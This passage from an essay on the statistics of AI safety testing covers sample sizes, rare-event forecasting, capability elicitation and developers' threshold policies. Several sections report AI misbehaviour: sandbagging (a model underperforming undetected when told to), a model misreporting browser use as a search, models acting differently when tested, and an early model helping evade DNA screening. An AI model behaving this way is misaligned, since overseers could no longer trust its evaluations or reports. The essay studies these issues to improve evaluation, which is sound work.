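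Kaur's figures also treat the two models' results as unrelated, although developers usually give both models the same prompts. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing such models prompt by prompt, which reduces the uncertainty if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the one-sided test would need about 1,900 prompts, still nearly four times as many as AdvBench contains.

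### Similar prompts are not separate trials

All of these calculations treat each prompt as an independent trial. But test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar versions.

The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the rate of dangerous output after a run with none then rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate, though it is far more accurate than ignoring the correlation.

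In real tests the effect can be larger. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error three times as large, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

A clean run also can't show how strongly the results cluster, because every result is the same. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the usual error bar shrinks to zero, as it did for thyroid cancer in the albiglutide trial. Miller's correction for grouping also comes to zero, so it doesn't help. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other formulas, which give an upper limit of about 0.7% for 520 clean prompts, but for grouped prompts researchers still have to take the correlation from earlier tests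 or assume a cautious value. These are established statistical methods, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for putting error bars on model tests, describes all of its own as decades old.

Red-team attempts are easy to miscount. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Repeated answers to the same prompt can also be miscounted. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that readers can calculate a rate per prompt from this (0.3% to 3.1%), but because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, they can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what matters to users.

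### Do test prompts resemble real use?

The upper limit of 0.6% applies only to prompts like those in the test. If real users ask for things the test left out, a clean run gives no upper limit on how often the model will respond harmfully to those requests.

Kaur compared two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, by two measures. That is unsurprising, because most people aren't trying to get harmful answers. A better comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

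Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original harmfully, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording.

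Test prompts can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts it had built around cases its existing models handled badly. AAP reported that, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

One remedy is to test new models on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations with an older model, removing its last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Researchers count the misbehaviour in the new answers to forecast how often it will occur after release, then check the forecasts against what happened. Across several releases, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

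Some forecasts were much further off. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), includes forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think they can fix. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it was usually better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

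The simulation makes the prompts more realistic, but it can still miss rare events. OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a run of a million would miss it about 90% of the time.

### Forecasting what a small test didn't find

Researchers can learn more from each prompt by sampling many answers, because a model's answers vary and a harmful one may appear only on the thousandth try. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. The share that got at least one harmful answer rose to 74% when they sampled 10,000 varied answers to each request.

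Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen across many more prompts. They estimate the chance of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small test and look at how the highest chances grow with the number of prompts. The logarithm of the highest chance tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts.

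Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.25 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 for the worst in 100,000, which is a 2% chance of a harmful answer. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 prompts, even if an ordinary test that sampled one answer to each had found nothing.

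Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000. For misuse, such as requests for dangerous chemical recipes, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for a quantity that can vary by many factors of ten, but it is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because counting every possible harmful answer would have taken too much computation. Each forecast also relies on only the ten worst prompts in the small test and assumes that later prompts will come from the same source, which would not be true of an attacker who learns what works.

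Angell and colleagues have a way of estimating the chance of a harmful answer to each prompt from fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original would give it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an answer. This let them estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, and they tested it only on fairly small models.

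In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events using only a model's answers. Their method splits a rare event into several more common steps. To find the chance of an extremely long answer, for example, they might take the prompts that gave the longest tenth of answers, search among similar prompts for the longest tenth of those, and repeat. Three steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They estimated some probabilities with as few as 200 tests.

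So far they have applied this only to answers that are far too long or repetitive. Length increases gradually, so it can be used to measure the search's progress, but instructions for a weapon may have no similar scale. They also generated their prompts from random numbers and caution that the results aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Can the model do it at all?

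Whether a model can produce something harmful is a separate question from how often it does, and it matters more when the danger comes from a determined attacker. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000, someone who repeats it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. A model that has learned to refuse may very rarely produce harmful answers and still have the capability.

One genuine success shows that the model has the capability, however many failures came before it. A failure is evidence against the capability only to the extent that the attempt would have worked on a capable model. If the testers' method brings out an existing capability 90% of the time, one failed attempt has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which divides the odds that the model has the capability by ten. If the method works only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.95. If the method can't work, the ratio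 is 1, and no number of failures changes the odds.

In practice, tests can miss a dangerous ability because they limit how much text a model can process. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers let it process at least 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Repeating the test a thousand times with a lower limit would have shown only that the models failed under that limit. On AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, about 8% were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

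A larger budget doesn't always help. On a test of healthcare questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. It recommends reporting how scores change as the budget grows, and treating a score that is still rising as a lower limit on what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that unless a claim about a model's capabilities includes how the testers tried to elicit them, it is only a claim about a test set-up.

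*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". That is right if ruling out means certainty, but skilled testers' failure to produce harmful output can still be good evidence of safety. In an example from Kaur, a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would shift the odds ninefold towards safety. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take a clean run of about 4,400 ordinary prompts to shift them as much. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would shift the odds only 1.5-fold.

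Those percentages are invented, and testers would have to measure the real ones. They can find out how often their method works when a capability exists by trying it on a model known to have that capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the testers succeeded with them. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a failed attempt has a likelihood ratio closer to 0.1 or to 1.

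## What do AI developers conclude when tests find no dangerous capability?

Leading AI developers set capability thresholds in their policies, levels of ability at which a model could help someone cause severe harm. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that makes the model harder to steal. Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, so its safeguards often depend on what the developer does when it isn't sure.

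### Two rules for an unclear result

Under one rule, a developer adds safeguards only if tests show that the model has a dangerous capability. Gupta and colleagues used such a rule, "material uplift", for attack plans. Under the other rule, which Anthropic's policy followed in May 2025, a developer adds safeguards unless tests rule the capability out. The policy required stricter protections for any model that had reached a threshold and, Anthropic explained, for any model it hadn't yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one.

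The second rule resembles a harm margin, with the capability threshold as the limit. The developer must apply the safeguards unless it can show that the model's capability is below the threshold.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can answer 60% of the questions in some field, and a developer tests two models. One is harmless and would get 50% right in the long run, and the other is dangerous and would get 65% right. The table shows how often each would get safeguards if the developer judged it by the 95% interval around its test score.

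| Model and rule | 100 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, safeguards only if danger is shown | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Harmless, safeguards unless danger is ruled out | 46% | 2% |
| Dangerous, safeguards only if danger is shown | 17% | 56% |
| Dangerous, safeguards unless danger is ruled out | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 questions, the first rule leaves the dangerous model without safeguards five times in six, while the second restricts the harmless model almost half the time. As with drugs, the first rule gives developers a reason to run small tests, and the second gives them a reason to run large ones if the model is harmless.

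### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which were stricter than those for any of its earlier models, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on the protections early because it expected a model to need them fairly soon, though the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary standard.

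Anthropic called the decision proactive and noted that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But the policy's wording seems to have left it little choice, because Anthropic could hardly have found the model to be far below the threshold if it didn't know whether the model needed the protections.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use a computer. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches High, the lower of two risk thresholds, in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report on the model's tests and safeguards, says the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this but treated it as High anyway. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing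 the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI described its evidence about GPT-5 in almost the same words.

OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT Agent is worth copying. Its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and ChatGPT Agent was slightly better. OpenAI argued that each improvement might look minor, but together they could push a model past the threshold. A developer who only compares each model with the last one could miss the combined improvement. A test needs about 1,560 independent questions per model to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 55%, and the largest biology test whose size OpenAI gave had 350. Five such rises in a row would add 25 percentage points, even though each might have been "not significant".

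Some of the negative results for ChatGPT Agent were also weak evidence. SecureBio gave it ten questions from each of two biology tests, and it scored lower than o3, an older model. But the agent had apparently changed during testing and was answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded it was less capable than o3.

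In another exercise, outside experts looked for help designing new biological threats and "did not find significant uplift" beyond existing resources. OpenAI didn't report how many scenarios they tried or how much uplift they could have missed. "Significant" probably means "important" here rather than "statistically significant", an ambiguity that Hemming and colleagues also found in drug trials.

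OpenAI was more careful about its numerical scores. It described them as lower bounds on what the model could do and warned that its confidence intervals might be too narrow, because they account for variation in a model's answers to the same question but not for the chance involved in which questions are on the test.

### "Scored below this threshold"

By 2026 OpenAI was applying similar caution to the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during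 training and testing.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

OpenAI instead reported that Astra fell short of the Critical level in biology. The table shows four tests in which the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Where OpenAI tested two versions, the table gives the better score.

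| What the model predicts | Amount of data | Threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will assemble properly | 1,100 sequences | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 411 mutations, about half given to the model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 3 viruses, 35 cell receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 30 days of sequencing | 9.40 | 12.58 |

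For the first three, OpenAI wrote that Astra "scored below this threshold", and for the last that its score "did not cross this threshold". It called the thresholds "indicative", and a survey of 14 outside experts helped set the last three. OpenAI reports both the amount of data and the threshold, but in the discussion it compares a single score with the threshold and doesn't give an interval.

Readers can roughly calculate the interval for the virus shells. The score is a correlation between predicted and actual results, and with 1,100 independent sequences its 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.57. The test ruled out a score of 0.60, so OpenAI could have made a stronger claim than it did.

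That is still only a claim about the test. These experiments are stand-ins for dangerous work, and OpenAI wrote only that a low score on the protein test "may indicate limited Critical capabilities".

An interval can also make a bad test look precise. In an older test that OpenAI was retiring, the model had to predict which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one did. The threshold was 30%, and Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one candidate at random would give the right answer 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra answered more than how much biology it knew. Perhaps it chose several candidates or none. If the test had one task for each of its 492 binding sites, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.6%, but that narrow interval would be nearly worthless as evidence of Astra's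 ability.

Models may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests, the model could do so undetected. This makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in the biology tests.

In the same document, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at safely handling hateful requests that included images, and described the drop as "not statistically significant", a phrase familiar from drug trials. That doesn't show that the drop was small. OpenAI got this right elsewhere, in a note added six days after publication, where it wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

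OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. Its conclusions, as quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), are blunter than those of 2025. Both new models "meet" the High threshold in biology, and the smaller one, Sol, "does not reach" the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz doubted that either model was Critical in biology but was "not so confident" that they weren't, partly because of possible sandbagging. That much doubt could be enough to require safeguards under a rule that requires them unless a capability is ruled out.

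### Asking for stronger evidence

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, the paper that proposed 95% power for uplift trials, also recommends that researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If the result is not significant, the paper recommends running an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". It also recommends reporting p-values both with and without correction for multiple tests, because a strict correction can hide a real risk, as it may have done in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial.

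The paper measures uplift as a ratio of performance with and without AI, and gives 5 as an example of the smallest effect of concern. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, a trial needs about 53 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, but about 530 for a doubling. The Active Site interval, 0.24 to 2.62, lies entirely between one-fifth and 5, so that trial would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 5 but fail one with a limit of 2. A limit of 5 looks too lenient for the worst harms, since a model that quadrupled people's chances of making a virus hardly seems safe.

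When someone succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is sensible if people really can't do the task unaided, but in a small trial an infinite ratio could easily be luck. If 20 volunteers are split evenly between the two groups, only one succeeds, and the AI makes no difference, there is a 50% chance that the one who succeeds is in the AI group.

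*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials like these. They favour reporting estimates with intervals over labelling results significant or not significant. They also warn about problems that can produce a false null result, such as people in the control group secretly using AI. If a model doubles the success rate but a fifth of the control group uses it too, the measured ratio of success rates will be only about 1.7 instead of 2.

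The guidelines recommend a significance cut-off of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect, to prevent false positives. This doesn't suit tests for harm, because a trial with 80% power at the usual cut-off would have only about 50% at 0.005. Researchers could avoid the problem by using the strict cut-off for claims that AI has an effect and an equivalence test for claims that it has none.

Most of the tests in system cards don't involve volunteers, so guidelines for randomised trials don't cover them. A separate standard called STREAM covers these tests. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, STREAM sets criteria in six areas for reporting tests of AI models, starting with chemical and biological threats, but excludes randomised trials. A developer would need both standards to cover all of its evidence.

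### Room for error

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, even with every restriction removed. The developer lists the ways someone could use the model to cause one, designs harmless tasks that the model would have to be able to do first, and trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks. If the model still can't do them, it probably can't cause a catastrophe either. This assumes that the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, and that the testers thought of everything a real attacker would.

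Clymer and colleagues ask for a margin of safety, a gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous, because better prompts or software might reveal abilities that the testers missed. A harm margin, by contrast, is the limit itself. Testers can measure the gap by giving the model easier versions of a dangerous task. A model that fails even the easy versions is further from being dangerous than one that fails only the hardest.

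On the protein test, the score rose from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.40 for Astra, so two more rises of that size would reach the threshold of 0.60. On the virus shell test, the two models scored almost the same. Astra is closer to the threshold on the virus shell test, but if these trends continue, scores may reach the protein threshold first.

Clymer and colleagues expected that as models improved, developers would no longer be able to argue that their models were incapable of harm, and would have to rely on controls instead. This has already happened for hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra because it trusted its safeguards, not because it thought the model was incapable. But developers also test safeguards by looking for failures, so they can misread a null result there too. When OpenAI's separate filters were off, an early version of Astra rarely refused SecureBio's requests for help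 evading DNA order screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) notes that versions with full safeguards refused throughout. If SecureBio had tested only those versions, it wouldn't have found the weakness, which OpenAI then fixed.

### Can developers work this way?

Choosing a margin requires deciding how much uplift is tolerable, and nobody has agreed on that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that readers can't compare developers' results because developers use different tasks and criteria. Google, for instance, had experts judge an early Gemini model's answers to 50 hostile questions. This didn't measure uplift because there was no comparison with people working without AI.

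The FDA's limits for diabetes drugs were debatable too, but companies had to plan trials large enough to meet them. OpenAI's survey of 14 experts is a start, and it would be more useful if OpenAI published how much the experts disagreed.

The time a trial takes is a harder problem. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. In the Active Site trial, the laboratory work alone took about eight weeks, and no developer is likely to hold back every model for that long.

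*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using past trials to predict uplift from a model's scores on ordinary tests, and saving new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is too high. This could work eventually, but very few trials have been run, and they measured different things. For now, a wide margin of safety is probably more reliable. A developer doesn't need a precise estimate for a model that is far enough below a threshold, and can add safeguards to one that is close without waiting for a trial, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

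That will sometimes mean restricting harmless models and inconveniencing biologists with legitimate questions. Anthropic admits that its filters may occasionally block legitimate requests. It tries to limit this by targeting long, detailed help with weapons rather than single facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. It also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence.

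A false alarm that leads a developer to add a filter does much less harm than one that keeps a useful drug off the market, so developers can tolerate quite a lot of false alarms. This argument is weaker for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. If the developer of such a model can't rule out a dangerous capability, the only reliable safeguard may be to withhold the model. Once the model is released, the developer can't take it back if later tests find the danger.
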